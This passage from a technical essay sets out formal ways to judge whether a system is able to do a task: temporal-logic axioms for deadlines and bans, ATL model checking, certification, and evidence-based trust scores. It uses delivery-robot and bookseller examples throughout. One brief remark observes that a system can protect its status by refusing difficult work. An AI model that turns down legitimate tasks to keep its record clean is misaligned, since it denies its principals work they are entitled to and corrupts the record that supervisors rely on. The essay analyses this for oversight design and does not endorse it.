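$$\big(\mathrm{TASK}_G(\phi,\psi)\,\mathcal{S}\,\mathrm{AGREE}_G(\phi,\psi)\big) \to \big(\psi \wedge \neg E_G\,\phi \to \mathrm{DISC}_G\,\phi\big) \qquad \text{(t7)}$$

Suppose $G$ agreed to a task and has had it ever since. If $G$ is not bringing about the objective at the instant of the deadline, that instant is a disconfirmation.

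If $G$ finishes early, the task ends then, so $G$ has not had it continuously up to the deadline and t7 does not apply. Cancelling a task would also end it before the deadline, so t7 would not need a separate cancellation clause. Otherwise the task ends at the deadline, so a missed deadline produces one disconfirmation, not a new one every minute afterward.

The earlier axiom about failed attempts, b7, counts a robot on its way upstairs at 9:03 as having failed, but t7 does not, because the deadline is noon. A designer who adopts t7 should probably drop b7, since otherwise the robot would still lose its status on every trip. t7 also covers inactivity. If a bookseller forgets about an order, b7 does not apply because the bookseller has not attempted anything, but t7 counts the missed deadline as a failure.

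A missed deadline disconfirms the ability to bring about $\phi$ at all, unless $\phi$ itself includes the time. A bookseller that agrees to supply a book within seven days but takes eight is no longer deemed able to supply it. Troquard accepts this. The bookseller may well be able to supply the book eventually, but it missed the date it had agreed with the manager.

The system also has to achieve the result itself. If a colleague carries the robot's parcel upstairs to the desk at eleven, the robot has not delivered it, so the robot's task continues until noon, when t7 records a disconfirmation.

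Since t7 applies only to agreed tasks, a system can protect its status by refusing difficult work. For example, a bookseller who turns down every hard order will never miss a deadline on one. A supervisor who wants to know about refusals has to record them separately.

### The booksellers

Troquard applies these axioms to the order for two copies of *Robinson Crusoe*. Let $\sigma_1$ be the bookseller that sent its copy, $\sigma_2$ the one that had none in stock, and $\sigma_3$ the closed shop that $\sigma_2$ had relied on.

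When the manager learns that $\sigma_3$ has closed, it uses t2 to withdraw every current deemed ability of every group that contains $\sigma_3$, not only the individual abilities of $\sigma_3$. These groups may need $\sigma_3$ to do what they are deemed able to do. A repository of 20 services has $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ such groups, but the manager only has to deal with those that are deemed able to do something.

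Later, $\sigma_2$ announces that it has changed its business model and can now supply the book. The manager believes it. Let $\phi$ be the supply of the book and $\psi$ a reasonable deadline.

| Instant | What happens | What follows for $\sigma_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $t$ | The manager declares $\sigma_2$ able | Confirmation (t1), so deemed able |
| $t'$ | The manager and $\sigma_2$ agree on the task | $\sigma_2$ has the task (t4) |
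| Between $t'$ and $t''$ | $\sigma_2$ does not supply the book | Keeps the task (t6) and is still deemed able (lbda1) |
| $t''$ | The deadline arrives | The task ends (t3); disconfirmation (t7), so not deemed able |

The manager could rely only on $\sigma_2$'s word at $t$, but the deadline limited how long a mistake could last. If they had agreed on a task with no real deadline, $\sigma_2$ could have kept its status indefinitely by continuing to promise the book for next week.

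Four more consequences follow from the axioms, although Troquard does not draw them.

### A supervisor cannot excuse a missed deadline on the spot

Suppose the delivery robot has agreed to deliver by noon, the lift is broken, and the supervisor wants the robot to keep its status. Under t7, noon is a disconfirmation. If the supervisor declared the robot able at noon, noon would also be a confirmation under t1, and no instant can be both.

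The supervisor can restore the status at the next instant, so the robot is off the list for one minute in a system that works in minutes and for a day in one that works in days. A one-minute gap hardly matters unless a dispatching program checks the list during it. The supervisor cannot avoid the gap by agreeing at 11:30 to a new deadline of three o'clock, because the original task is still due at noon.

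Legal systems sometimes go further and change past legal facts. King, Dignum and Jonker give the example of a monarch who enacts a law that all fences must be white. Parliament then retroactively repeals the monarch's power to make laws, which reverses the enactment. Troquard's supervisor cannot do this. A declaration at 12:01 restores the robot's status only from 12:01 onward, and the disconfirmation at noon remains in the record.

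A supervisor who expects to excuse certain failures could write the exceptions into the agreement. For example, if the deadline is "it is noon and the lift is working", the deadline does not pass at noon when the lift is broken, so the robot keeps both its task and its status.

### A success can lift a ban

If the designer keeps b4, which counts every success as a confirmation, a supervisor's declaration that the system is unable to perform a task lasts only until the system next succeeds at it. Suppose the robot fails a brake inspection at 8:00 and the supervisor declares it unable to make deliveries. The robot is already on its way upstairs and arrives at 8:05. Under b4 it is deemed able again, although nobody has repaired the brakes. A lucky success would also override the declaration.

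A late delivery can also restore the status, depending on how the supervisor words the result. Suppose the robot misses a noon deadline and delivers the parcel at 12:25. If the result is "the parcel is on the desk", the robot loses its status at noon and regains it at 12:25. If the result is "the parcel is on the desk by noon", the late delivery does not achieve it, so the robot does not regain its status.

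The bookseller $\sigma_1$ had one copy of *Robinson Crusoe*, and by b4 selling that copy confirms its ability to sell one. It is therefore deemed able to sell a copy just when it has none left. Marino and colleagues find the same flaw in their own example, where the broker still has the power to sell the goods after they are gone. They fix it with a rule that the sale ends the power. In Troquard's logic, a rule that a sale disconfirms the ability to sell would contradict b4, so the manager has to wait until the next instant to withdraw the status by declaration.

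A designer who wants bans to last can restrict b4. Let $B$ mean that the supervisor is banning the system now, or banned it earlier and has not declared it able since:

$$B = E_{\{m\}}\neg\mathrm{CAN}_G\,\phi \;\vee\; \big(\neg E_{\{m\}}\mathrm{CAN}_G\,\phi\;\mathcal{S}\;E_{\{m\}}\neg\mathrm{CAN}_G\,\phi\big).$$

The restricted axiom is then

$$E_G\,\phi \wedge \neg B \to \mathrm{CONF}_G\,\phi.$$

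The axiom for groups, b5, needs a similar restriction because it includes b4 as a special case. With both restrictions in place, only the supervisor can lift a ban. But if the supervisor wants to keep an unsafe robot from moving, withdrawing its permission is more direct, since a robot that is not deemed able may still be allowed to work.

### Untried systems can have tasks

The axioms don't require a system to be deemed able before the supervisor agrees a task with it. The supervisor can therefore test a new robot by giving it a delivery. If the robot succeeds, it is deemed able under b4, and if it misses the deadline, it is still not deemed able.

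*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory (2025)* raises the question of how to delegate a new task, or any task to a new agent, as the "cold-start problem", and leaves it open. *Intelligent AI Delegation (2026)* takes a more cautious approach, in which delegating a complex task may involve careful matching of the task to an agent's capabilities. A designer could build a strict version of this into Troquard's logic with the axiom

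$$\mathrm{AGREE}_G(\phi,\psi) \to \mathrm{CAN}_G\,\phi.$$

This would make recovery much harder. After missing the noon deadline on day 11, the robot would stay off the list until the supervisor declared it able, unless it delivered a parcel that nobody had assigned to it. The axiom suits work in which a trial could do serious harm, if the supervisor has another way to check ability.

A supervisor who tries out a new system may have to answer for the result. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems (2025)* notes that people who delegate tasks can be liable for negligence if they do not take reasonable precautions in choosing an agent. Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, illustrate the limits of this responsibility with a mental health consultant who releases a patient from a psychiatric ward, who then goes home and murders his family. Under the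 axiom they favor, the consultant is responsible for making the murders possible, which could support a charge of negligence. A stronger axiom could make the consultant directly responsible for the murders, but they argue that legal systems do not generally accept it. By the same reasoning, a supervisor who sends out an untried robot is responsible for making an accident possible, but did not personally cause it.

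### A ban on a supplier misses the sellers who depend on it

When the manager withdraws the abilities of every group that contains $\sigma_3$, the group consisting of $\sigma_2$ alone keeps its abilities, even though $\sigma_2$ depended on $\sigma_3$ for the book. If $\sigma_2$ lists other titles that it would also have to buy from $\sigma_3$, it is still deemed able to supply them, and the next client may also receive an apology.

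A record of past sales would not reveal the dependence. Norman and Reed adopt an old legal principle that whoever acts through another has acted themselves. If $S_x A$ means that $x$ is responsible for achieving $A$, their axiom is

$$S_x S_y A \to S_x A.$$

When $\sigma_2$ arranges for $\sigma_3$ to supply a book, $\sigma_2$ is responsible for supplying it, which seems right because the client ordered from $\sigma_2$ and will complain to $\sigma_2$ if the book never comes. But if the manager's system counts the sale as $\sigma_2$'s success, b4 confirms the ability of $\sigma_2$ alone. The sale shows that $\sigma_2$ can supply books while $\sigma_3$ is open, but the entry omits that condition.

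A manager who knows about the arrangement can make the ban work as intended by deeming the pair able instead of $\sigma_2$ alone. Norman and Reed distinguish responsibility for getting something done from doing it personally. Using that distinction, the manager could instead list the result as "$\sigma_2$ sends the book from its own stock", which a purchase from $\sigma_3$ would not satisfy. Both methods require the manager to ask where the books come from. *Overlaying Governance* also describes limits on how many times agents may pass delegated authority along. A rule against passing orders on at all would have ruled out $\sigma_2$'s arrangement, but the manager would still have to find out whether sellers were obeying it.

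Another optional principle would cause the opposite problem. Troquard suggests that in some settings it is reasonable to let any confirmation for a group also count for every larger group containing it. Suppose the manager adopts this principle and bans the pair $\{\sigma_1, \sigma_3\}$ because $\sigma_3$ has closed. The next time $\sigma_1$ sells a copy of the same book, the sale confirms the ability of $\sigma_1$ and therefore of the pair, so the ban on the pair ends while $\sigma_3$ is still closed.

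### The robot's record under the full logic

Suppose the supervisor and the robot agree each morning on a delivery by noon, and the result includes the words "by noon". The designer keeps b4 and drops b7. The verdicts then depend on what the supervisor declares. One supervisor might make no declarations, while another might trust the manufacturer's documents, excuse the broken lift and distrust the software update.

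| Time | No declarations | Declarations on days 1, 11 and 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Morning of day 1 | Not deemed able | Deemed able |
| From the delivery on day 1 until just before noon on day 11 | Deemed able | Deemed able |
| Noon on day 11 | Not deemed able | Not deemed able |
| Afternoon of day 11 and morning of day 12 | Not deemed able | Deemed able |
| After the delivery on day 12 | Deemed able | Deemed able |
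| Day 13, after the update | Deemed able | Not deemed able |

Both supervisors follow the axioms, but they disagree at three of the six times in the table. The axioms alone determine the status at noon on day 11 and whenever the robot makes a delivery. At any other time, the supervisor can change the status by declaration.

On day 13, the second supervisor can cite the update as a reason for withdrawal, but t2 does not require a reason for the declaration. To find out which of them is right about the new software, a supervisor has to look beyond the record, for example at how the robot now works.

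## Ability derived from a model of the system

An engineer who knows how a robot moves and how a building works can check, before the robot has made any trips, whether it is able to deliver a parcel to a desk. The engineer lists the situations that can arise and everything the robot and its surroundings can do in each, then works out whether the robot can always reach the desk in time. Troquard contrasts such models, which contain what a designer knows in advance, with abilities people discover from experience.

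The best-known logic for such models is Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL). Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman designed it for systems whose behaviour depends partly on surroundings they do not control (*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, 2002). In ATL, a system is able to bring about a result if it can act so that the result follows whatever the others do. Older logics could express that a result happens in every possible future, or in at least one, but neither condition matches ability. A robot that can deliver can also stay in the post room, so delivery does not happen in every future. If delivery happens in one future, that may be only because everyone else happened to help.

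### Games and strategies

ATL describes a system and its surroundings as a game, which Alur and colleagues call a concurrent game structure. It has four parts:

- a fixed number of players, such as a robot and a porter
- a finite set of states, each with a list of the basic facts that are true in it
- for each player in each state, one or more available moves
- a rule that gives the next state once every player has chosen a move

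A player with only one move in a state has no choice there, so games in which players take turns are a special case.

A strategy is a complete plan for a player. It assigns a move to every finite history of states the player might have been through. If a group $A$ follows a set of strategies $F_A$ from state $q$, the other players' choices still leave a range of possible futures, written $out(q, F_A)$. The formula $\langle\!\langle A \rangle\!\rangle \Diamond \phi$, which means that $A$ can ensure that $\phi$ eventually holds, is true at $q$ if and only if

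$$\text{there is an } F_A \text{ such that every future in } out(q, F_A) \text{ reaches a state where } \phi \text{ is true.}$$

The order matters. The group has to settle on its strategies first, and these must then work against everything the others might do.

### A robot and a porter

Suppose a building has two lifts, and each morning a porter closes one for cleaning. The robot then has time for one trip before noon.

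| State | Who chooses | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| $s$: the robot is in the post room | Porter | Close the east lift (go to $e$) or the west lift (go to $w$) |
| $e$: the east lift is closed | Robot | Take the east lift (go to $l$) or the west lift (go to $d$) |
| $w$: the west lift is closed | Robot | Take the east lift (go to $d$) or the west lift (go to $l$) |
| $d$: delivered by noon | Nobody | Stay in $d$ |
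| $l$: too late | Nobody | Stay in $l$ |

A program finds the states from which the robot is able to deliver by working backward from success. It starts with the set $\{d\}$ and repeatedly adds every state from which the robot can ensure that the next state is already in the set. The first pass adds $e$, where the robot can take the west lift, and $w$, where it can take the east lift. The second pass adds $s$, because both of the porter's moves lead to states in the set. The third pass adds nothing, so the program stops. The robot is able to deliver from every state except $l$, and its strategy is to take whichever lift is open.

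Now suppose the robot must choose a lift at the same moment the porter closes one. The robot can no longer ensure a delivery, since the porter might close the lift it picks, but the porter cannot ensure a failure either, since the robot might pick the other lift. In ATL, if a system cannot ensure a result, it does not follow that anyone can prevent it.

### Why a supervisor might prefer a model

The biggest advantage of using a model is that nobody has to risk a trial. Elgesem's lion has never had the chance to catch a zebra, but a good enough model of its speed and strength would show whether it could. Some systems also need to be more reliable than any trial could show. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* puts the acceptable failure rate for safety-critical systems at around $10^{-8}$ per hour, or about one failure in 11,400 years of continuous operation.

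A model also covers rare situations. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, compare ways of verifying autonomous systems, including model checking, in which a program explores every possible run of a model. These include runs where a lift fails during a fire alarm. If a run breaks a requirement, the program shows that run step by step so the engineer can see what went wrong. Testing covers only a sample of runs, so it cannot establish that bad behaviour is absent.

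A positive verdict also provides a strategy for achieving the result. Alur and colleagues note that, for the kinds of results ATL describes, any player that can win can do so with a strategy that depends only on the current state. An engineer can install that strategy as a table with one move per state.

The check is fast, taking time proportional to the size of the game and the length of the formula, but games can be large. A building described by 30 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a certain door is open, can have more than a billion states.

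### How much help to assume

Requiring an agent to succeed whatever the others do is a demanding standard. If the porter's possible moves include closing both lifts, the robot is not able to deliver, even if no porter has ever done this. ATL also gives a different result for Troquard's example of Ann, who can turn the lights on, and Bill, who can turn them off. If each can interfere with the other, Ann is not able to turn the lights on and Bill is not able to turn them off.

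Engineers therefore usually assume some cooperation. In an example from Alur and colleagues, a train requests permission from a gate controller to enter a crossing, and the controller can grant the request, refuse it or delay. The train alone cannot ensure that it gets through, because the controller might refuse forever. But if a controller that receives infinitely many requests must also grant infinitely many, the train can ensure that it gets through by repeating its request after every refusal. A weaker assumption, that the controller may not leave a request pending forever, is not enough, because each refusal ends the request and the controller can keep refusing.

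Neither assumption would help a robot with a noon deadline, since a lift that is certain to be repaired eventually may be repaired after noon. The supervisor needs a more specific assumption, such as that the lift will work all morning. If that assumption is false, the supervisor's verdict that the robot can perform the task may be wrong.

### When the model is wrong

Fisher and colleagues describe model checking as "garbage-in, garbage-out". Every model leaves things out, and a proof about the model does not cover what it omits. They observe that current approaches to certification often assume that engineers can identify a finite list of hazards in advance and that these hazards will not change during the system's life. These assumptions are reasonable for a lift but much less so for a robot that shares corridors with people or a system that continues to learn.

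The requirement can also be wrong. An automated air traffic controller could prevent all conflicts by grounding every aircraft, so Fisher and colleagues want regulators to specify how busy a system should be as well as what it must avoid.

An engineer could build the model from records of the system's past behaviour, but it would cover only situations that have already occurred. A model based on the delivery robot's first ten days, for example, would not include a broken lift. A proof about such a model would add little to the record and would lack the main advantage of this approach.

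The usual reply is that engineers should validate the model against the real environment and monitor the system in operation to detect when an assumption fails. This is a good reply, but it means the supervisor still needs observations to justify trusting the model, although far fewer than trying the system in every situation would require.

### What the robot can see

Suppose the porter marks the closed lift with a paper notice that the robot cannot read. The robot still has a winning move in state $e$ and a different one in state $w$, but it cannot tell the states apart, so it has to make the same choice in both. Always taking the east lift fails in $e$, and always taking the west lift fails in $w$. Standard ATL still counts this robot as able to deliver, because it allows strategies that depend on facts the robot cannot detect.

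Logics with imperfect information correct this. Under the definition in *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2015), an agent is able to do a task only if it has a single strategy that succeeds in every future it considers possible. The robot that cannot read the notice is therefore unable to deliver, even though it will sometimes pick the open lift by luck.

Ability can also depend on memory. If the porter closes the lifts alternately, only a robot that remembers yesterday's closure can work out today's. *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* (2018) therefore attaches a type of strategy to each verdict, so the verdict applies to agents with that type of strategy rather than to agents in general.

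Incomplete information makes the check much harder. Alur and colleagues show that for a single player, the time required can grow exponentially with the size of the game. For several players who cooperate but see different things, no algorithm can answer the question in every case. Engineers can avoid this second problem by considering only strategies without memory. A finite game has finitely many of those, so a program can in principle try them all.

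### What the installed program does

ATL treats the robot as free to choose any available move, but its program already determines which one it makes. Suppose the robot can read the notices, but its program always sends it to the east lift. A winning strategy exists, but the robot still misses the noon deadline whenever the east lift is closed. This is probably the most serious difficulty for a supervisor, because the supervisor is sending out the robot with that program.

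To check the program, an engineer replaces the robot's choices with the program's and checks whether every remaining future ends in a delivery. In ATL, this condition is written $\langle\!\langle \varnothing \rangle\!\rangle \Diamond\,\text{delivered}$, where the group is empty because the robot has no choices left. The program that always takes the east lift fails this check, and the sequence $s, e, l$ is a counterexample.

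Engineers can also generate the program from a proven model, and Fisher and colleagues report that many modern tools can do this. Alternatively, program model checking applies the same methods to the actual code. This removes most of the doubt about whether the model matches the program, but it can be slow, and it does not show whether the description of the building is right.

These methods work much less well for neural networks. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* argues that nobody has a mathematical account of such networks that would support safety proofs for a whole system. Researchers have proved narrower properties, for example that small changes to an input leave the output nearly the same. For other properties, engineers rely on tests, whose results are hard to generalise. A vehicle that gets through a complex intersection may still fail at a simpler one.

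Fisher and colleagues suggest dividing a system into three layers and verifying each by suitable methods. The reactions layer handles low-level control, the rules layer handles normal decisions, and the principles layer handles unexpected situations in which the system may need to break a rule. For the delivery robot, an engineer could prove that the rules layer always chooses the lift recorded as open, and test separately how well the camera reads notices. If the camera misreads one notice in 200, the robot will go to the wrong lift about once in 200 mornings, despite the proof. The division still helps the supervisor see where the remaining risk lies.

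### From a proof to a decision

Few supervisors can assess a proof themselves, but certification lets them rely on an independent body that checks whether a system complies with regulations. Fisher and colleagues stress that this is a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. Someone still has to decide which properties matter and what evidence is sufficient.

One proposal for identifying those properties is to start with how people obtain licences for the same work. A written exam is a reasonable test of a person, who cannot memorise everything and so has to reason about the subject. Software might store the answers, so an examiner should test it in realistic scenarios or prove that it applies the knowledge correctly. The examiner also has to consider abilities that no exam covers because every person has them. For example, a human pilot would notice if a wing came off, but an autopilot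 might register only the instability that followed.

In 2020 Fisher and colleagues considered it infeasible to certify large autonomous systems against existing standards, partly because those standards were written for human readers. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a narrower certificate, which sets the highest level of autonomy at which an AI agent may operate, given its technical specification and environment. The developer submits the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and a third party runs its own evaluations. A change to the specification or environment can invalidate the certificate. The certificate limits how independently an agent acts and does not show that it does the job well. A certificate of ability could take the same form, covering a stated result under stated conditions for a stated version of the system.

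A supervising program could then compare the certificate with each task. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* describes a program that breaks a request into fields, including task type, objects involved, preconditions and expected effect, and checks that the agent's demonstrated capabilities cover every field. If the program cannot read a required software version, it leaves the match undecided, and the agent does not get authority to act. In Troquard's logic, the supervisor could turn a successful match into a confirmation by declaring the system able.

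*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) sets out a research agenda for proving properties of the certification process itself. One goal is to prove that an agent that works properly after a repair can always regain full certification. Another is to prove that an agent with a revoked certificate cannot enter new contracts.

### The robot's record under a model

The delivery robot's building has only one lift. Suppose the manufacturer's documents include a certificate that the robot can make deliveries to the third floor by noon as long as the lift works, and that this certificate is based on a proof about the installed program.

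| Day | Does a strategy exist, whatever the lift does? | Does a strategy exist if the lift works? | Does the certificate cover today's delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, morning | No | Yes | Yes |
| 11 | No | Yes | No, the lift is broken |
| 12, morning | No | Yes | Yes |
| 13 | No | Yes | No, the software is new |

Without any assumption about the lift, the robot does not count as able to deliver on any day, even the eleven days when it did, because it delivered together with the lift and could not have ensured the result alone. Under Troquard's axiom b4, however, each of those deliveries confirms the robot's ability.

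A supervisor who relies on the certificate deems the robot able on the morning of day 1, before any trial. If the documents contained only the manufacturer's assurance that the robot was able, the supervisor would have no model to check, and later deliveries would not provide one.

On day 11 the lift is broken, so the certificate does not apply, and a supervisor who knows this would not send the robot. The missed delivery does not count against the certified claim, which covers only days when the lift works. If the robot had missed noon with the lift working, the proof would have been about the wrong model or program. The certificate applies again as soon as the lift is repaired, so the robot does not need a successful delivery on day 12 to regain its status.

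The update on day 13 does not change the moves available to the robot, so a winning strategy still exists, but the supervisor no longer knows whether the program follows one. The robot therefore loses its status without having failed, whereas under Troquard's axioms it keeps that status unless the supervisor intervenes. It may regain the status quickly. Fisher and colleagues note that engineers can sometimes rerun an old proof on a new version and repair only the steps that no longer work, and Feng and colleagues would allow a faster renewal after minor updates. However, if the update replaced the neural network that processes the robot's camera images, there may be no proof to rerun, and the supervisor would have to rely on new tests.

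## Ability as a degree of evidence

A supervisor who relies on tests must decide how much each result should count. One option is to adjust an estimate of the robot's ability after each success or failure, so that a missed delivery lowers the estimate without canceling the effect of earlier deliveries. Wang and Singh built such a model for settings like online markets, where buyers cannot inspect the sellers. It describes a record by the share of successes and by a certainty from 0 to 1, which measures how firmly the evidence establishes the system's success rate. A robot with one success and no failures has the same share as a robot with a thousand successes and no failures, but the certainty is much higher for the second.

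### From a record to a certainty

Suppose a system succeeds at some fixed but unknown rate $x$. Before there is any evidence, the model treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so the graph of the distribution is a flat line at height 1. After $r$ successes and $s$ failures, the distribution becomes

$$f(x) = \frac{x^r(1-x)^s}{\int_0^1 y^r(1-y)^s\,dy}.$$

This curve rises above the flat line at rates that fit the record and falls below it elsewhere. Certainty is half the area between the two:

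$$c(r,s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^1 |f(x)-1|\,dx.$$

The measure uses half the area between the curve and the line because the area under each is 1. The area where the curve is above the line therefore equals the area where it is below, and using the full area would count the same shift twice.

After one success, the curve is the straight line $f(x)=2x$, which crosses the flat line $f(x)=1$ at $x=0.5$. The region above the flat line is a triangle with base 0.5 and height 1, so the certainty is 0.25. If a failure follows, certainty drops to about 0.19, even though the supervisor has twice as much evidence.

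Wang and Singh prove that certainty grows with the amount of evidence if the share of successes stays the same. It is about 0.45 after five successes and five failures, and about 0.76 after fifty of each. They also prove that, for a fixed amount of evidence, certainty is lowest when the results conflict most. With four results, certainty is 0.54 if all agree, 0.35 if they split three to one, and 0.29 if they split evenly. An earlier model by Audun Jøsang, which Wang and Singh adapted, gives 0.80 in all three cases because its certainty depends only on the number of results.

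High certainty is not praise, since ten failures in a row produce the same certainty as ten successes. The model therefore divides certainty into belief and disbelief, in proportion to the successes and failures. With $\alpha = r/(r+s)$,

$$\text{belief} = \alpha c, \qquad \text{disbelief} = (1-\alpha)c, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = 1-c.$$

The delivery robot's record then looks like this:

| Time | Successes | Failures | Certainty | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
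|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning of day 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| End of day 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| End of day 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.28 |
| End of day 11 | 10 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| End of day 12 and on day 13 | 11 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

Under a rule that one failure removes the ability, the robot loses the ability on day 11 and fully regains it on day 12. In this model, the missed delivery lowers the robot's certainty by a seventh, and the next success restores only a little of that. The robot would need seven successes in a row after the failure to exceed its day 10 level. The count treats every failure alike, so the broken lift makes no difference. The manufacturer's documents make no difference either, because the model starts from a uniform distribution. A supervisor who trusts the documents could start from a different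 distribution, and Wang and Singh conjecture that certainty would behave in the same way for other well-behaved distributions.

### Discounting old evidence

A plain count of successes and failures ignores their order. A robot that failed ten times and then succeeded ten times gets the same count as one that did the reverse, though most supervisors would much rather send out the first.

When a system's performance changes over time, the usual remedy is to discount the old evidence before adding the new. Suppose a system had 40 successes and 10 failures in one period, then 25 of each in the next. A plain sum gives a success rate of 65 per cent. If the supervisor first halves the old results, the rate is 45 out of 75, or 60 per cent, which is closer to how the system now performs. Heavier discounting makes the estimate respond faster to changes but leaves less evidence, which keeps certainty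 low.

Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, let the results themselves set the discount. Their method scores how well the past has predicted the present:

1. Take the past success rate $\alpha$ and the distribution $f$ that the newest batch of results supports.
2. Compute $e = \sqrt{\int_0^1 f(x)(x-\alpha)^2\,dx}$, a typical distance between the old rate and the rates that the new results make plausible.
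3. Add $1-e$ to a running tally of good predictions and $e$ to a tally of bad ones. Scale both by the certainty of the old and new evidence, so that a thin batch hardly counts.
4. Use the share of good predictions as the weight on old evidence. The tallies start at 0.9 and 0.1, so at first the past gets nine tenths of its full weight.

They tested this in a simulation in which a client dealt with a provider in batches of 50 transactions. The providers followed six patterns. One gave good service 90 per cent of the time. Another turned bad halfway through, as a scam artist might after building a reputation. A third alternated between good and bad service, as a restaurant might with experienced waiters at dinner and novices at lunch. The others were random or drifted. The researchers compared their method with no discounting and with fixed discounts across the whole range.

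For the steady provider, the self-adjusting weight beat every fixed one. For the provider that turned bad, heavy fixed discounting predicted well but kept certainty low because it discarded so much evidence. No method could predict the alternating provider, and the errors were all close to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the self-adjusting method gave a low certainty there, which could warn a client to stay away. Wang and colleagues accept that their method is not always the most accurate, but they prefer it because nobody has to know in advance how the provider will behave.

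They also predicted the ratings of five sellers on Amazon Marketplace, who had between 60 and 452 ratings each. The method's average error was 0.34, against 0.35 for the best fixed weight, which was 0.82. With only five sellers, that difference is too small to show that the method predicts better. It is more impressive that the method matched the best fixed weight, which the researchers could find only by trying them all. Wang and Singh had noted that marketplace ratings lean positive, partly because only sellers with high ratings survive to make many sales, so the test also provides little evidence of how the method handles sudden collapses.

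This method cannot respond to the robot's software update on day 13 until the new software has produced some results. A supervisor who knows about the update can discount the earlier results by hand, which in Wang and Singh's model means multiplying belief and disbelief by the same factor. Halving both lowers certainty from 0.64 to 0.32 but leaves the share of successes at eleven in twelve. The supervisor can therefore record that less is known about the robot without implying that it has become worse. New trials should follow. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that self-driving cars need some road testing for each software version, because reliability does not always improve from one version to the next.

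Discounting works for second-hand evidence too. In one of Wang and Singh's examples, Alice reports eight good and two bad transactions with a provider, and Bob reports one good and four bad. Jon, who is deciding whether to use the provider, gives Alice's report a weight of 0.2 and Bob's 0.9. Every combination of belief, disbelief and uncertainty corresponds to exactly one pair of counts, so Jon can convert the discounted reports back into evidence and add them up. The total is about 1.2 good and 3.2 bad. Without discounting, the total would have been nine good and six bad, and Jon would have reached the opposite conclusion.

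### A threshold from the costs of error

A supervisor still has to decide whether to send the robot out. That decision should depend on whether the robot is good enough, and the distribution $f$ gives a probability that it is. Wang and Singh suggest that an agent can choose a level of certainty and compute how much evidence it would need to reach it, but certainty alone is a poor guide to this decision.

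Let $P$ be the probability that the robot meets the required success rate. Let $C_T$ be the cost of trusting a robot that does not meet it, and $C_R$ the cost of refusing one that does. Trusting the robot has an expected cost of $(1-P)C_T$, and refusing it has an expected cost of $P\,C_R$. Trusting is therefore cheaper when

$$P > \frac{C_T}{C_T + C_R}.$$

The threshold is 0.5 if wrongly trusting the system is as bad as wrongly distrusting it, and 0.95 if wrongly trusting it is 19 times as bad. A supervisor who requires 95 per cent out of habit is in effect accepting that ratio.

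Suppose the robot may miss noon at most one time in 20. From the flat starting line, the probability that it meets this limit is 0.43 after ten successes, which is below even the lowest of these thresholds. The probability falls to 0.12 after the failure on day 11 and rises to 0.14 after day 12. The failure lowers this probability far more than it lowered certainty, because one miss in 11 is fairly good evidence that the robot doesn't meet a limit of one in 20. A robot with no failures would pass the 0.5 threshold after 13 deliveries and the 0.95 threshold after 58.

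Those figures suit a status that will last for some time. If the supervisor is deciding only about tomorrow's delivery, the expected failure rate is enough. With a uniform prior, Laplace's rule of succession gives this rate as $(s+1)/(r+s+2)$ after $r$ successes and $s$ failures. *Formal Trust Model for Multiagent Systems*, an earlier version of Wang and Singh's work, builds this rule into its model. After ten successes and no failures the rate is one in 12, which is still too high. It takes 19 successes without a failure to bring it below one in 20.

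### Counting failure-free trials

Engineers often ask the question without any starting distribution. How many trials must a system pass, with no failures, to support the claim that its failure rate is below $q$? If the rate were $q$ or higher, the chance of $n$ successes in a row would be at most $(1-q)^n$. To claim a lower rate with confidence $C$, the engineer needs that chance to be no more than $1-C$, so

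$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 90 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5,990 | 9,209 |

*Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a programming textbook, gets the same 44 by calculating the odds run by run, with 43 runs giving 98.92 per cent confidence and 44 giving 99.03. For small failure rates, the number of trials is roughly a constant divided by the rate. According to *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), the constant ranges from 2.99 to 9.21 as the required confidence rises, so even extreme confidence only about triples the number of trials. The failure rate affects that number much more. At one delivery per working day, 5,990 deliveries would take about 24 years. After the robot's first ten deliveries, a supervisor can claim with 95 per cent confidence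 only that it fails less than about 26 per cent of the time.

For driving, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates that a car would need to drive about 844 million miles without failure to show a rate of $7.1 \times 10^{-9}$ failures per mile, at 95 per cent confidence and with a safety factor of 2.

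Engineers can reduce the burden by making the tests harder. If a targeted test raises the failure rate from 1 per cent to 30 per cent, the textbook's figure for 99 per cent confidence falls from 458 runs to 13. They can also claim less. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that a new aircraft type may have only about a thousand test flights behind it, while the whole fleet may eventually make a hundred million or more. But certification need only justify confidence in, say, the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Flights in those months then provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. Similarly, a supervisor could approve the robot for a week of low-value parcels and extend the approval as deliveries accumulate. With this approach, early users carry some of the risk of the test.

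A failure during the trials increases the number of trials needed. To rule out a failure rate of one in 20 at 95 per cent confidence, the supervisor needs 59 deliveries if none fails and 93 if one does. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) likewise finds that an additional failure greatly increases the number of runs a self-driving car needs.

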